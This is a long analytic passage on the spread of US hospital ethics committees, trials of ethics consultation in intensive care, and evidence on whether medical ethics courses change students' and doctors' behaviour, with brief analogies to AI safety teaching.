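Seven of the 17 committees were in New Jersey, where about 39% of the larger hospitals in the sample had one, compared with under 3% elsewhere. The Quinlan ruling had prompted 71% of the New Jersey committees and only 10% of the others. The ruling gave doctors legal protection if they consulted a committee. It therefore had a large effect in New Jersey, where it was binding, but very little elsewhere, although the case was famous throughout the country.

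The committees of 1983 did very little, reviewing about one case a year on average. The busiest reviewed 2.25. Physicians made up about 57% of the members, and three committees consisted entirely of physicians. Only a quarter of the committees let patients request a meeting, and 19% let them attend. When asked about benefits, 73% of the chairs mentioned clarifying the issues and 60% mentioned legal protection for the hospital and its staff. The chairs generally thought the committees did less to increase the influence of patients and families.

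### How much growth came before the requirement

In its 1983 report on life-sustaining treatment, the President's Commission encouraged hospitals to set up ethics committees. Around the same time, the federal government issued the Baby Doe regulations, named after a disabled newborn, which required aggressive treatment for severely impaired babies unless it would be futile or only prolong dying. Hospitals and doctors did not want federal investigators reviewing these decisions. By the end of 1984, the American Hospital Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics had endorsed ethics committees as an alternative, and the American Medical Association did so soon afterwards.

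Most of the growth came well before any national requirement. *The Status of Hospital Ethics Committees in Pennsylvania* (1998) cites a 1989 national survey in which 60% of hospitals had a committee. Of the 254 Catholic hospitals that gave a founding date in a 1993 survey, 62% had set up their committee between 1983 and 1989, and another 12% between 1969 and 1979. The oldest of these Catholic committees may have begun as "medical-moral" committees, which reviewed procedures such as sterilisation against Catholic teaching.

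Another court case preceded the requirement. In 1983 a car accident in Missouri left Nancy Cruzan, aged 24, in a permanent vegetative state and dependent on a feeding tube. Her parents asked for the tube to be removed, but the state opposed them because Missouri required "clear and convincing evidence" of what the patient herself would have wanted. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against the parents, holding that Missouri could set this standard, but it also recognised that competent patients have a constitutional right to refuse unwanted treatment. New witnesses to her wishes then came forward, the state dropped its opposition, and doctors removed the tube.

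Public anger over the case led to the Patient Self-Determination Act, which took effect in 1991 and requires hospitals to tell patients about their right to direct their own care. In 1992 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, began requiring hospitals to have a "mechanism" for considering ethical issues in patient care. Aulisio doubts the timing was a coincidence.

The accreditor let hospitals appoint a consultant or hold a regular forum instead of forming a committee, but McGee, Spanogle and Penny report in *Successes and Failures of Hospital Ethics Committees* that committees were the most common choice. By the end of the decade, over 90% of hospitals had one. Roughly two-thirds of the growth since the early 1980s therefore came before the requirement.

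The requirement probably mattered most to small hospitals. In the Catholic survey, the six hospitals with no means of handling ethical issues were rural and averaged fewer than 80 beds. Some states also passed their own laws. In 1987, Maryland became the first to require ethics committees, according to McCarrick's *Ethics Committees in Hospitals*.

The figures in this history are less reliable than they look. Later writers have misreported the 1% estimate. Chen and colleagues apply it to hospitals with more than 400 beds, although the survey found committees in over 4% of hospitals with more than 200 beds. Bernt, Clark and colleagues give it as fewer than 1%. Later surveys may also have counted committees that only wrote policy, which the 1983 researchers left out, but that can't account for much of the growth. Even if the researchers had counted all 25 committees that hospitals first reported,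 the share in their sample would have been about 4%, compared with 60% at the end of the decade.

According to Aulisio, the 1992 change turned an existing recommendation into a requirement. Some hospitals may therefore have formed committees before 1992 in response to the accreditor, so the share of the growth unrelated to it is probably somewhat smaller than two-thirds.

Aulisio attributes the spread to new technology, which created urgent moral choices that medical science could not resolve, among people who held different values. This explains why hospitals wanted some way to handle such cases, but it explains the timing less well. Respirators and dialysis had been in use for years before the 1980s, and the committees that already existed saw one case a year. Fear of lawsuits and federal investigators, together with endorsements from hospital and medical associations, better explains why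 the share of hospitals with committees rose from 1% to 60% in under a decade.

### Many committees, few cases

Ellen Fox, a physician and specialist in health care ethics, led two national surveys of hospital ethics services. The first, in 1999 and 2000, covered a random sample of 600 hospitals. Fox (2016) recalls in *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* that an estimated 19% of hospitals had no consultation service. Most of the others handled zero to three cases a year, although a few large teaching hospitals handled up to 300. Only 5% of the people giving consultations had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics.

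When the results appeared in 2007, bioethicists called them a "wake-up call". The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the field's professional association, published a code of ethics and a report on the skills consultants need, and later began certifying individual consultants.

The follow-up survey, *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (2022), again sampled 600 hospitals and repeated 16 of the original questions. Hospitals were now carrying out about 68,000 consultations a year, 94% more than in 2000, but the median hospital still did three a year. The median more than doubled in hospitals with at least 400 beds, and the gap between large teaching hospitals and small non-teaching ones widened. The consultants' level of education had not changed, and the share of hospitals that formally evaluated their consultation service had fallen from 28.0% to 19.1%.

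Some things improved. *After 20 Years, Concerns About Hospital Ethics Consultation Services Remain* (2021), an account by the survey's funder, the Greenwall Foundation, reports that consultants were recording their advice in patients' notes more often and in more detail. Every hospital let anyone involved in a case ask for a consultation, and very few required permission from the attending doctor or the patient. In 1983 most committees did not let patients ask for a meeting.

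Fox attributes the widening gap to the people who wrote the new standards. They were mostly academic bioethicists at large teaching hospitals, but three-quarters of American hospitals have fewer than 200 beds. A similar gap could open in AI safety if researchers at leading universities write a syllabus and colleges without safety specialists have to teach it.

Ethics programmes are also short of money. In the Danis survey, 97% of hospitals had a programme, but 76.3% funded no staff time for it, and the average was 0.3 of a full-time post. Large hospitals most often named a lack of resources as their programme's greatest challenge. The smallest hospitals more often named underuse, because staff did not know about the service or saw no need for it.

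Three cases a year may be enough. A 40-bed hospital may rarely face serious disputes about life support, and its staff may resolve most of them by talking to the family. But Lappetito and Thompson had heard that doctors regularly disregarded patients' wishes about treatment, so they thought Catholic hospitals used their committees too little.

In the Taipei hospital that Chen and colleagues studied, doctors made 14 of the 37 requests for help over disagreements between staff and family, but only 3 of the 16 over disagreements among staff. Nurses made the rest. The numbers are small, but senior doctors seem slower to ask for outside advice when a colleague disagrees with them.

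### How a hospital can comply on paper

The accreditor requires a hospital to have some process through which staff, patients and families can raise ethical problems and other matters likely to cause conflict. It does not specify who should run the process, what training they need, how many cases they should see or how anyone should judge the results. A hospital can comply with a written policy, a list of committee members and a phone number, even if nobody ever calls the number.

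Inspectors seldom look further, according to hospital ethicists and managers interviewed for *The Joint Commission's Updated Ethics Standards Spark Debate* (2023). Cynthia Barnard, a vice president of quality at Northwestern Memorial HealthCare in Chicago with 30 years' experience of Joint Commission visits, said inspectors usually did not raise ethics. Occasionally they checked the policy and the committee's charter and confirmed that staff and patients could reach the committee. They never asked her about members' training or whether the process worked. Renee McLeod-Sordjan, who directs medical ethics at Northwell Health in New York, said much the same.

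These are only two people's recollections, but they fit the survey results. If inspectors had regularly asked for evidence of quality, fewer hospitals would probably have stopped evaluating their services. Inspectors also visit a hospital only about once every three years and have hundreds of standards to check. Thomas Cunningham, a bioethics director at the health company Kaiser Permanente, points out that the accreditor's standards for infection control are much more specific than its standards for ethics.

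Accreditors of computer science degrees could easily write a similar AI safety requirement. Departments would comply by filing a syllabus, so the number of compliant departments would be a poor measure of what students had learned.

### Removal and return

In December 2022, while cutting about 400 standards, the Joint Commission announced that it was retiring the ethics requirement. Accounts differ on whether the change took effect that month or in February 2023. In the Hastings Center's *Where is Clinical Ethics in the Revised Hospital Accreditation Standards?*, McLeod-Sordjan, Robert Swidler and Joseph Fins protested that the accreditor had apparently not consulted bioethicists. They thought it had assumed that ethics was already part of hospitals' daily life and no longer needed a rule. They wrote that many consultation services depended on the requirement for what recognition and funding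 they had.

The Joint Commission reversed its decision within months. From 27 August 2023 it again required hospitals to have a process for ethical issues, and it changed the wording from "follow" the process to "develop and implement" it. The Joint Commission's *Requirement for addressing ethical issues* described the change as reinforcing a longstanding expectation, not adding a new requirement. An anonymous commenter on the Hastings Center essay suggested that bioethicists' complaints prompted the change, but the Joint Commission did not give that as its reason.

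The accreditor has since kept the ethics requirement through a much larger cut, removing 714 other requirements from the hospital programme for its 2026 standards, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission Standards Receive Significant Updates*. The Joint Commission's *Disposition of Changes for the Hospital Program* (2025) shows that the ethics requirement has a new number but the same wording. Since 1 January 2026 it has been part of the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), under a goal about building a culture of safety, and hospitals must document their process.

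The accreditor's list of changes links many of its rules to the federal conditions that hospitals must meet to treat Medicare patients, but it gives no such link for the ethics rule. If the accreditor dropped the requirement again, federal regulations would apparently not replace it, although state laws such as New York's would still apply. The subject depended on a single sentence that the accreditor could delete with little warning, even though it had seemed permanently established after thirty years.

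Barnard explained that ethics is vulnerable in such revisions because hospitals press the accreditor to limit new standards to practices with evidence that they improve quality and safety. The evidence for ethics consultation is mixed.

### Trials in intensive care

Lawrence Schneiderman of the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues published the best-known trial in *JAMA* in 2003. In the intensive care units of seven American hospitals, nurses looked for adult patients whose treatment had led, or was about to lead, to a conflict over values. For example, the staff might disagree among themselves about whether to continue aggressive treatment, or a family might want treatment that the staff considered futile.

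The researchers randomly assigned 551 such patients to two groups. They offered an ethics consultation for 278 of them, provided that the treating doctor agreed. The other 273 received usual care, in which any member of staff could still ask for a consultation. In total, 211 patients in the consultation group and 77 in the usual-care group received one.

The researchers compared the groups as assigned, whether or not each patient had a consultation. This keeps the comparison fair, because doctors who accept a consultation may differ from those who refuse. But it tends to understate the effect of consultation, since over a quarter of the comparison group received one too.

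Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group averaged 8.66 days there, compared with 11.62 in the usual-care group. They also spent less time in intensive care (6.42 days against 7.86) and on a ventilator (6.52 against 8.22). These differences were statistically significant, but a difference of about one day in artificial feeding was not. Most staff and relatives were satisfied with the consultations and did not feel that the consultant had pressed them into a decision.

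In the consultation group 63% of patients died, compared with 57.8% under usual care. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that consultation had shortened treatment without affecting mortality. Uday Nanavaty, a critical care doctor who reviewed the trial in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* (2003), noted that it might have been too small to detect a real difference of five percentage points. A rough calculation supports him, since the results are compatible with a death rate anywhere from about three points lower in the consultation group to about thirteen points higher.

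Schneiderman also worked on a later trial at a San Francisco hospital, which tested whether consultants could prevent conflicts by stepping in early (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013, *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*). Researchers assigned an ethicist to patients who had been in intensive care for five days, whether or not anyone had noticed a disagreement. Assigning an ethicist made no difference to length of stay, treatment, cost or satisfaction.

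Chen and colleagues ran a much smaller trial in three surgical intensive care units in Taipei, with patients for whom a doctor or nurse had already asked for help. The differences in this trial were large.

| Trial | Patients | When the consultant stepped in | Days in intensive care, consultation against usual care | Deaths in hospital, consultation against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneiderman, seven US hospitals | 551 | Staff had seen a conflict or expected one | 6.4 against 7.9 (average, patients who died) | 63% against 58% |
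| Andereck, San Francisco | 384 | After five days, conflict or not | 11 against 11 (patients who died) | 32% against 25% |
| Chen, Taipei | 62 | A doctor or nurse had asked | 17 against 30 (median, all patients) | 79% against 72% |

Consultation thus seems to shorten treatment when there is already a dispute to resolve, and to make no difference when there may not be one. That is plausible, but with three trials it is only a guess, and the Taipei result is weak evidence. Families and staff there reached a consensus on the goal of treatment in 85% of consultation cases and 24% of the others, but the researchers defined consensus differently for the two groups. In the consultation group, they counted a consensus if the family and staff followed any option the consultant had suggested. In the other group, the family and staff had to agree on an option without that help. The staff also knew which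 patients had a consultant, which may have made them more optimistic or more active.

Reviews disagree about how strong the evidence on ethics consultation is. *Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Minimizing Physical Restraints Use in Intensive Care Units*, an overview of research on intensive care, finds moderate to high quality evidence that consultation shortens stays by about 1.2 days and does not affect deaths. Evidence Aid's *Insufficient evidence to know whether formal ethical involvement in case management* (2020) reports that a 2019 review by Cochrane, an organisation known for strict reviews of medical evidence, could not tell whether such involvement is effective.

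*The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 randomised trials of ways to involve patients and families in intensive care decisions, including the Schneiderman and Andereck trials. Among patients who died, those in the intervention groups had slightly shorter stays in intensive care, by about 0.15 of a standard deviation, which the researchers thought might not matter in practice. They found no clear effect on deaths, relatives' depression or anxiety, or the quality of decisions. Most of these trials tested family meetings, decision aids or palliative care, so the results provide little evidence about ethics committees specifically.

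### What the trials leave unmeasured

None of the trials measured whether patients received the treatment they would have wanted, although that was the issue in both the Quinlan and Cruzan cases. Without that information, we can't tell whether shorter treatment before death was good for patients, who might have refused the treatment or wanted every possible day. The slightly higher death rates in the consultation groups are hard to interpret for the same reason. Families may have felt able to stop unwanted treatment, or consultants may have nudged them towards giving up.

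The term "nonbeneficial treatment" obscures this problem. Andereck and colleagues defined it as life-sustaining treatment for patients who had been in intensive care for five days and then died in hospital. Doctors can't apply that definition at the bedside because they don't yet know which patients will die. A treatment with a one-in-five chance of saving someone would count as nonbeneficial whenever it failed.

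Counting only patients who died also weakens the comparison. Random assignment makes the full groups alike, but consultation may affect who dies and when. If it led doctors to withdraw treatment from a few patients who would otherwise have lived, those patients' stays, probably short, would be counted among the consultation group's deaths and make its treatment of dying patients look more efficient.

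Chen and colleagues list four outcomes that Fox and other researchers proposed for judging ethics consultation: whether the decision was ethical, whether people were satisfied, whether staff learned anything and whether the conflict was resolved. Satisfaction is the easiest to measure and the most commonly used, but it is a poor guide, since a doctor may be pleased only because the consultant agreed with him. Chen and colleagues found no instrument for measuring whether a decision was ethical or what staff as a group had learned.

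The trials were also badly suited to detecting a change in norms. Researchers assigned patients within the same units to different groups, so the same doctors often treated both. If years of working with an ethics committee had taught those doctors to talk to families earlier and more honestly, patients in both groups would have benefited, and the trial would have found no difference. To detect such a change, researchers would have to compare hospitals with committees to similar hospitals without them. They could have done this in the mid-1980s, when hospitals were adopting committees at different times, but by the late 1990s few hospitals lacked one.

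## What do medical students gain from ethics courses?

Researchers have been studying ethics courses for medical students and residents since at least 1990, and most report that the teaching worked. How much this means depends on what they measured. A student can enjoy a course on informed consent, remember the rules, feel ready to explain an operation, and still rush a frightened patient into signing the form.

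### What researchers measure

Educators often rank the effects of a course from easiest to hardest to show. *Training pediatric residents on navigating moral events in contemporary ethical practice*, a 2026 account of a course for trainee children's doctors, uses four levels: reaction (what trainees thought of the teaching), learning, behaviour, and results for patients. The course's designers tested behaviour with a simulated case. Because they accepted that results for patients are hard to demonstrate, they looked for early signs of them in the trainees' written reflections.

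Studies of ethics courses usually divide the middle of the ladder more finely.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Questionnaires after the course | Students can enjoy a course that teaches them little |
| Knowledge | Multiple-choice, true-false or short-answer tests | Students may know a rule and not apply it |
| Confidence | Students' ratings of their own readiness | Ratings can rise without any gain in skill |
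| Reasoning | Interviews or written tests about a moral dilemma | The test tells students that there is a dilemma |
| Attitudes and intended behaviour | Written cases with a choice of answers | Students can guess which answer the profession approves |
| Observed behaviour | Actors playing patients, or patients' charts | Costly, and examiners often disagree |

A gain at one level may not lead to a gain at the next, and the psychologist James Rest's model of moral behaviour helps explain why. *The emerging trends of healthcare professions' ethics education in recent 10 years* (Yin, Wei and Zheng, 2026) describes the model's four steps, which are to notice the moral issue, judge what is right, put that judgement ahead of other aims, and act on it. A resident who says nothing about a senior surgeon's mistake may have failed at any of these steps, but a written test mostly measures the second.

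Tests with actors come closer to showing how students would act, but they are hard to score reliably. In *Performance-based assessment of clinical ethics using an objective structured clinical examination*, Singer, Robb and colleagues gave 88 final-year students from Ontario's five medical schools four acted cases about forgoing life-sustaining treatment, and scored them on a checklist of behaviours for each case. They used six cases with 66 students and 33 residents in *Evaluation of a multicenter ethics objective structured clinical examination*. The reliability of the six-case scores was 0.46, where 1 would mean that every case ranked the candidates alike. Examiners usually want about 0.8 before they fail anyone, which by the standard formula would take about 28 cases.

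### The 26 studies

*Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed review of ethics courses for students and doctors. It covers 26 studies in English, up to June 2019, that reported numerical results and either tested people before and after the teaching or compared them with a control group. Twenty of the studies came from the United States. The people taught were medical students in twelve studies, residents in twelve and qualified doctors on the staff of medical schools in two.

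Few of the studies had a strong design. Eleven had a control group, five described random assignment, and eight tested people again months or years later. Only one study had tests before and after the course, a control group and a later follow-up. Questionnaires were the most common instrument. Twenty-one studies used them, but only seven used a standard, validated one. Thirteen studies used knowledge tests, and two used examinations with actors.

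Nineteen studies found a statistically significant gain, four found none and three had mixed results. Of the eight with a follow-up, four found that the gain lasted, three found that it did not and one had mixed results. Moreira and colleagues could not link success to any teaching method or type of outcome, although all four studies without a gain had measured attitudes or behaviour. They conclude that teaching probably has a positive effect but that the evidence for it remains weak.

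The figure of 19 overstates the successes. One of the 19 papers found a significant change on only one of its six scales, another reported a dramatic improvement without giving the statistics, and a third compared two ways of teaching and found that the newer one did worse. Three others followed the same class of students in Glasgow. Dropping the first three papers and counting the Glasgow class once leaves 14 clear successes.

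Many participants were volunteers, who were probably more interested in ethics than their classmates. Participants usually knew which answers their teachers hoped for. Without a control group, researchers can't separate the effect of a course from the effects of growing older and spending more time around patients.

### The Glasgow class

In October 1996 Glasgow University replaced its traditional medical degree with a new one, in which students learned ethics mainly in small groups. In *Impact of a new course on students' potential behaviour*, Goldie, Schwartz and colleagues (2001) compared 111 students in their first year of the new degree with 51 from the last year of the old one, which taught ethics through lectures and large seminars. Both groups read short cases and chose from set answers. The researchers counted how often the choices matched the professional consensus.

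Students on the new course moved further towards the consensus than those on the old course, and their odds of choosing the approved answer were 1.73 times as high. If a student on the old course had a 50% chance of choosing it, a student on the new course would have had a chance of about 63%. The largest shifts were on autonomy, confidentiality and consent.

This kind of test directly measures whether students take on the norms of a profession, but it works only where the profession has agreed on the answers. A test for AI safety would be harder to build because specialists still dispute many of the cases it would use.

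*The impact of three years' ethics teaching, in an integrated medical curriculum* (2002) followed the same class to the end of its third year. The 85 students who completed every test improved in the first year, when they had 30 hours of mostly small-group teaching. They did not improve further in the next two years, when they had 14 hours, mostly of lectures, and no formal assessment in ethics. Moreira and colleagues count this as a gain that did not last, which seems too harsh, because the students' odds of choosing the approved answer were 1.42 times the starting level after one year and 1.30 times after three, a difference that could easily be chance. Goldie's doctoral thesis, *A focused evaluation of ethics education in Glasgow University's new medical curriculum* (2005), reports that the class was still above its starting level after five years. However, too few students from the old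 degree answered the third-year test for a comparison, so some of the lasting gain may have come from ordinary experience.

Students improved much more on some cases than on others. When a competent patient asked to stop life-prolonging treatment, they learned to explain their decision in terms of the patient's autonomy, competence and consent, and they could still do so in the fifth year. They improved little on the cases about reporting a colleague and about attraction to a patient. Of the students who chose the approved answer to these two cases, only 48% to 64% gave a reason that matched the profession's. During their first year, students on the old degree had moved away from the consensus on reporting colleagues.

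The course taught students to respect a patient's refusal, a lesson most of their seniors would support, but it did little to prepare them to act against a colleague. Much of what advocates of AI safety courses hope for, such as an engineer objecting to a rushed release, resembles acting against a colleague.

### Two trials with residents

Moreira and colleagues include a 1993 randomised trial of 85 residents at a university hospital. Half had no ethics teaching, a quarter had lectures, and a quarter had lectures plus case conferences with an ethicist. Afterwards the three groups had about the same level of knowledge, but the taught residents were slightly more confident about ethical issues (3.9 against 3.6 on a five-point scale).

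The researchers also described a patient for whom a breathing tube would be futile. Of the residents who had attended case conferences, 57% would have inserted the tube, compared with 82% of the untaught residents and 87% of those who had only had lectures. Defenders of ethics teaching hope for results like this, though it also suggests that lectures alone did nothing. But the conference group was only about 21 people, a quarter of the 85 residents, so the gap between them and the untaught residents amounts to about five people. The difference is also an improvement only if the researchers were right that the treatment was futile.

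The other trial shows how fast knowledge can fade. In *A randomized trial of teaching bioethics to surgical residents*, Robb, Etchells and colleagues (2005) assigned 31 residents to one of two seminars on informed consent, a traditional one or one that used actors playing patients. The traditional group scored higher on a checklist when the researchers watched both groups discuss consent with a patient (66% against 57%), and higher on a written test (73% against 60%). Three weeks later, the written test scores had dropped to 59% for the traditional group and 41% for the other.

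Moreira and colleagues list this trial among the four in which the gain lasted, apparently because the traditional group was still ahead. But the trial does not show a lasting benefit, because both groups had lost much of what they knew and neither could be compared with untaught residents. It is evidence against the idea that more realistic teaching must be better.

It is also hard to isolate a course's effect in studies with actors. In *Can professionalism be taught?*, surgical residents took the same six acted cases before and after a course, so they may have done better because they had already seen the cases. *Professionalism Training For Surgical Residents* avoids this problem by comparing residents from 2007, before a curriculum began, with residents from 2014. But the hospital, the patients and the intake of residents could all have changed in seven years.

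### Reviews since 2022

Newer reviews cover more studies but settle little. Pierson writes that "we don't know" whether ethics courses work, and draws on a 2022 review that found only eight studies of medical students' ethical decisions. Three of the eight were done in the United States, the latest of them in 1998. In one study, students who had taken a course reasoned more thoroughly but not necessarily better. In another, examiners disagreed so often that they could hardly grade the students.

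*A systematic scoping review of undergraduate medical ethics education programs* (2022) found 160 articles on teaching or assessing ethics between 1990 and 2020, and recommends interactive teaching by people from several disciplines. But it only describes what schools do, and does not estimate how well any of it works.

In *Medical professionalism education*, Sadeq, Guraya and colleagues (2025) reviewed eight earlier reviews of teaching about professional values and behaviour. Most reported improvements, but Sadeq and colleagues rated four of the eight as low in quality and four as critically low, and they found little information on whether the improvements last. The eight reviews cover 367 studies and 117,875 students, but 222 of the studies and 108,112 of the students come from one review that examined which students tend to be compassionate, not whether a course had made them so.

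Yin and colleagues sorted 145 studies from 2015 to 2025 by theme. The most common theme was competency, with 81 studies, but only 25 of those concerned behaviour, and 11 of the 25 were about bias and discrimination. Researchers also still use the weakest designs. *Peer‑led bioethics education in clinical rotations*, published in September 2026, reports what 44 students thought of sessions on ethics in surgery. Three-quarters had enjoyed them and 54.5% thought they could identify and discuss ethical issues, but the researchers did not test whether they could.

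### The hidden curriculum

Many medical educators think that ethics courses have small effects because students learn more about ethics on the wards, from how their seniors behave and from what earns praise or blame. This informal teaching is called the hidden curriculum. Frederic Hafferty and Ronald Franks made the best-known case for its importance in *The Hidden Curriculum, Ethics Teaching, and the Structure of Medical Education* (1994). They argued that all of medical training is moral training, and that formal ethics teaching is only a small part of it. For example, a student may hear in a lecture that patients deserve respect, then hear a popular consultant mock one, and learn from both. Their argument is sociological, and they did not measure how much formal and informal teaching each influence students.

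Surveys show that students do encounter such conduct. In the same year, *Do Clinical Clerks Suffer Ethical Erosion?*, by Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis, surveyed senior students at six medical schools in Pennsylvania. Of the 665 who replied, 58% said they had done something they thought unethical, 61% had seen other members of their team do so, and 62% thought they had lost at least some of their ethical principles. Only 36% of the students approached replied, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

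Similarly, in a 1996 questionnaire at Wake Forest University School of Medicine, 24% of first-year students and 55% of fourth-year students thought that derogatory comments by senior doctors about patients were sometimes or often appropriate. Yet about 70% of all the students said their personal code of ethics had not changed. The researchers questioned all four years at once, so the percentages come from different people, and the fourth-year students may have started medical school with different views.

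Residents report the same kind of pressure. *Ethics education for pediatric residents*, a literature review, cites a 2005 study of residents in American pediatric intensive care units, in which 54% said they had at times acted against their conscience in treating a child. The researchers recommended more ethics education, although many of these residents already knew a good deal of ethical theory. They may have acted against their conscience because somebody else was making the decision, which more teaching would not change.

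Other researchers have tested whether moral reasoning improves during medical training, as it generally does among young adults in higher education. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in stages, from avoiding punishment, to meeting other people's expectations, to applying general principles. *Changes in Students' Moral Development During Medical School* (Patenaude, Niyonsenga and Fafard, 2003) reports interviews with 54 students in Sherbrooke, Quebec, at the start of their first year and the end of their third. Thirty-nine stayed at about the same stage, eight moved up and seven moved down. The average stage did not change, though a more finely graded score fell slightly.

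Not all the evidence points to decline. One of the four studies in which Moreira and colleagues report a lasting gain followed moral reasoning over four years of medical school. *Components related to ethical decision making in medical science students*, a study of 1,235 students at an Iranian university, found that those who had completed more semesters scored slightly lower on ethical decisions, but those who had passed more clinical courses scored considerably higher. If contact with the wards mainly corrupted students, those with more clinical courses should have scored lower. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of educational interventions to enhance ethical sensitivity*, note that nursing students often notice ethical problems less readily than practising nurses do.

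There is good evidence that trainees see and take part in conduct they think wrong, but much less evidence that this cancels what ethics courses teach. To show that it does, researchers would need to follow students from the same course into wards with different habits, and none of these studies did. Less intensive teaching may be a simpler explanation for why scores stopped rising at Glasgow. Goldie regards role models as one of the strongest influences on students, but suggests that the scores stalled partly because lectures replaced small groups.

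AI companies also have a hidden curriculum, through which new engineers learn what gets a colleague promoted and which warnings managers ignore. The medical studies don't show how strong its effect would be, but it is a reason to test graduates of an AI safety course both when they finish and after a year at work.

### Is behaviour the wrong test?

Some ethics teachers think this asks too much of a course. The DeCamp Report of 1985, written by ten physicians and ethicists, proposed a minimum curriculum on the assumption that students' basic moral character had formed before medical school. The curriculum was meant to give people of sound character the intellectual tools and skills to act on it. On this view, a course succeeds if its graduates can recognise a moral problem, describe it in terms their colleagues share, and justify a decision. Like an anatomy course, it need not be judged by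 whether its graduates' patients live longer.

This is a fair reply to anyone who expects 28 hours of teaching, the median in American schools around 2000, to make people honest. Shared vocabulary also has practical value. A nurse and a surgeon who disagree about whether a patient can refuse an operation will make more progress if both know that the answer depends on the patient's capacity to decide, and that she may have this capacity even if her choice seems foolish. The Glasgow students' explanations of why a patient may stop treatment are good evidence that a course can teach this.

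But courses have a mixed record even by that standard. The residents taught in the 1993 trial learned no more than the untaught ones, and the surgical residents forgot much of what they had learned within three weeks. Written exams are also a poor test of whether students can recognize an ethical problem, since students know that an ethics question contains one.

In their own documents, the defenders also promise more than vocabulary. The DeCamp group wanted students to be able to obtain valid consent from patients, and hoped the curriculum would help good character show itself in behaviour. Accreditors require students to behave ethically towards patients. A department can reasonably offer an elective because the course teaches people to think clearly about hard cases. But when it asks a school to require the course and take the hours from another subject, it usually says that patients will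 be better off, so it is fair to ask whether they are.

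## Did ethics teaching change how doctors treat patients?

If ethics courses changed how doctors treat patients, the change should have come after the courses and been no bigger than the number of doctors who took them can explain. Changes in three practices are recorded well enough to test this way: telling patients they have cancer, asking women's permission before students examine them under anaesthesia, and caring for people who are dying.

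### Telling patients they have cancer

In 1961 the physician Donald Oken asked doctors at a Chicago hospital whether they told patients about a cancer diagnosis, and 90% preferred not to. In 1977 Novack, Plumer and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital, and 97% of the 264 who replied preferred to tell (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979).

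The two surveys covered different hospitals, and both measured doctors' preferences, not what they had told recent patients. The response rate in 1977 was also low, and doctors who favoured openness may have been more likely to reply. But these problems cannot explain the whole change. Even if every doctor who didn't reply preferred not to tell patients, 37% of the staff would still have favoured telling them, compared with about 10% in 1961.

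Ethics courses came too late to explain much of this. In 1974 only six of 107 American medical schools required any teaching in medical ethics, and three classes graduated between then and the 1977 survey. If doctors practise for forty years, all schools and classes are the same size, and every student in those three classes at the six schools took the course, then about 0.4% of practising doctors would have taken a required ethics course.

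| Assumption | Share of students taught | Graduating classes reached | Share of practising doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required teaching only, up to the 1977 survey | 6 of 107 schools (5.6%) | 3 of 40 | 0.4% |
| The same, up to publication in 1979 | 6 of 107 schools (5.6%) | 5 of 40 | 0.7% |
| Any school that taught ethics taught everyone, for ten years | 97 of 107 schools (91%) | 10 of 40 | 23% |

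Some of these assumptions make the share too low. Medical schools were expanding, so recent graduates made up more of the profession than they would have if every class were the same size, and a few more schools may have added a requirement after 1974. Others make it too high, because a student who took a first-year course in 1974 would not have graduated until 1978.

The last row is a deliberate overestimate. It counts every elective and passing mention as a course for all students, and it goes back to 1967, although no school that answered the 1972 survey required ethics. University hospitals employ many young doctors, but even if half the staff had graduated within the previous ten years, the figure would rise only to 45%, compared with the 97% of responding doctors who favoured telling.

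The dates also suggest that most of the doctors who had preferred silence changed their minds in mid-career. With forty-year careers, about 60% of the doctors practising in 1977 were already practising in 1961. If they had kept their old views and every newcomer had favoured telling patients, only about 46% of doctors would have favoured it in 1977, far fewer than actually did. A course for students can't directly change the minds of practising doctors, and the same limit applies to AI safety. Five years after every university began to require a course, only the five most recent classes would have taken it.

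In both surveys, doctors named clinical experience as the main influence on their policy, and those in 1977 also stressed medical school and hospital training. This is some evidence that teaching in a broad sense mattered, but few of them can have had an ethics course, so they probably meant what senior doctors had taught them on the wards. Novack and colleagues pointed out that clinical experience had produced two opposite policies, so doctors may not have known what shaped their views.

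*The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?*, an article on models of the doctor–patient relationship, warns that the causes of this shift are very hard to identify. Better cancer treatment is a plausible cause, since it is difficult to give someone months of chemotherapy without saying what it is for. It can't be the only cause, because Japanese doctors also had modern treatments but hid the diagnosis for longer. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, a study of Japanese public attitudes, says that doctors there gradually began to tell patients from the early 1990s, as informed consent became accepted policy and practice.

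American doctors became open about diagnosis sooner than about prognosis. In *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life* (2001), doctors said that even if a patient asked how long she had to live, they would give a frank estimate only 37% of the time. Otherwise they would give no estimate, or one they knew was too high or too low. By then most medical schools had taught some ethics for well over a decade.

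### Examining women under anaesthesia

Medical students have often learned to do pelvic examinations on women who were unconscious for surgery, sometimes for an operation unrelated to the pelvis. In many cases nobody had asked the woman's permission for this. The practice is a fair test of ethics teaching because consent is a basic principle, and obtaining valid consent was one of the seven items in the DeCamp Report's minimum curriculum of 1985.

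*Don't Examine without Me*, an article on the patient's role in teaching the examination, reports that women were already demanding specific consent in the 1980s. But students were still examining unconscious patients without it in the early 2000s.

In *Don't ask, don't tell*, Ubel, Jepson and Silver-Isenstadt (2003) asked 401 students at five medical schools in the Philadelphia area how important it was to tell a patient that a student would examine her under anaesthesia. Students who had completed their placement in obstetrics and gynaecology thought consent significantly less important than those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for students' sex and how many placements they had done, so general seniority probably doesn't explain it. But the study compared different students at one time rather than following the same students through the placement. The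 researchers recommended changing the placements so that students would perform the examination only after the patient had explicitly agreed.

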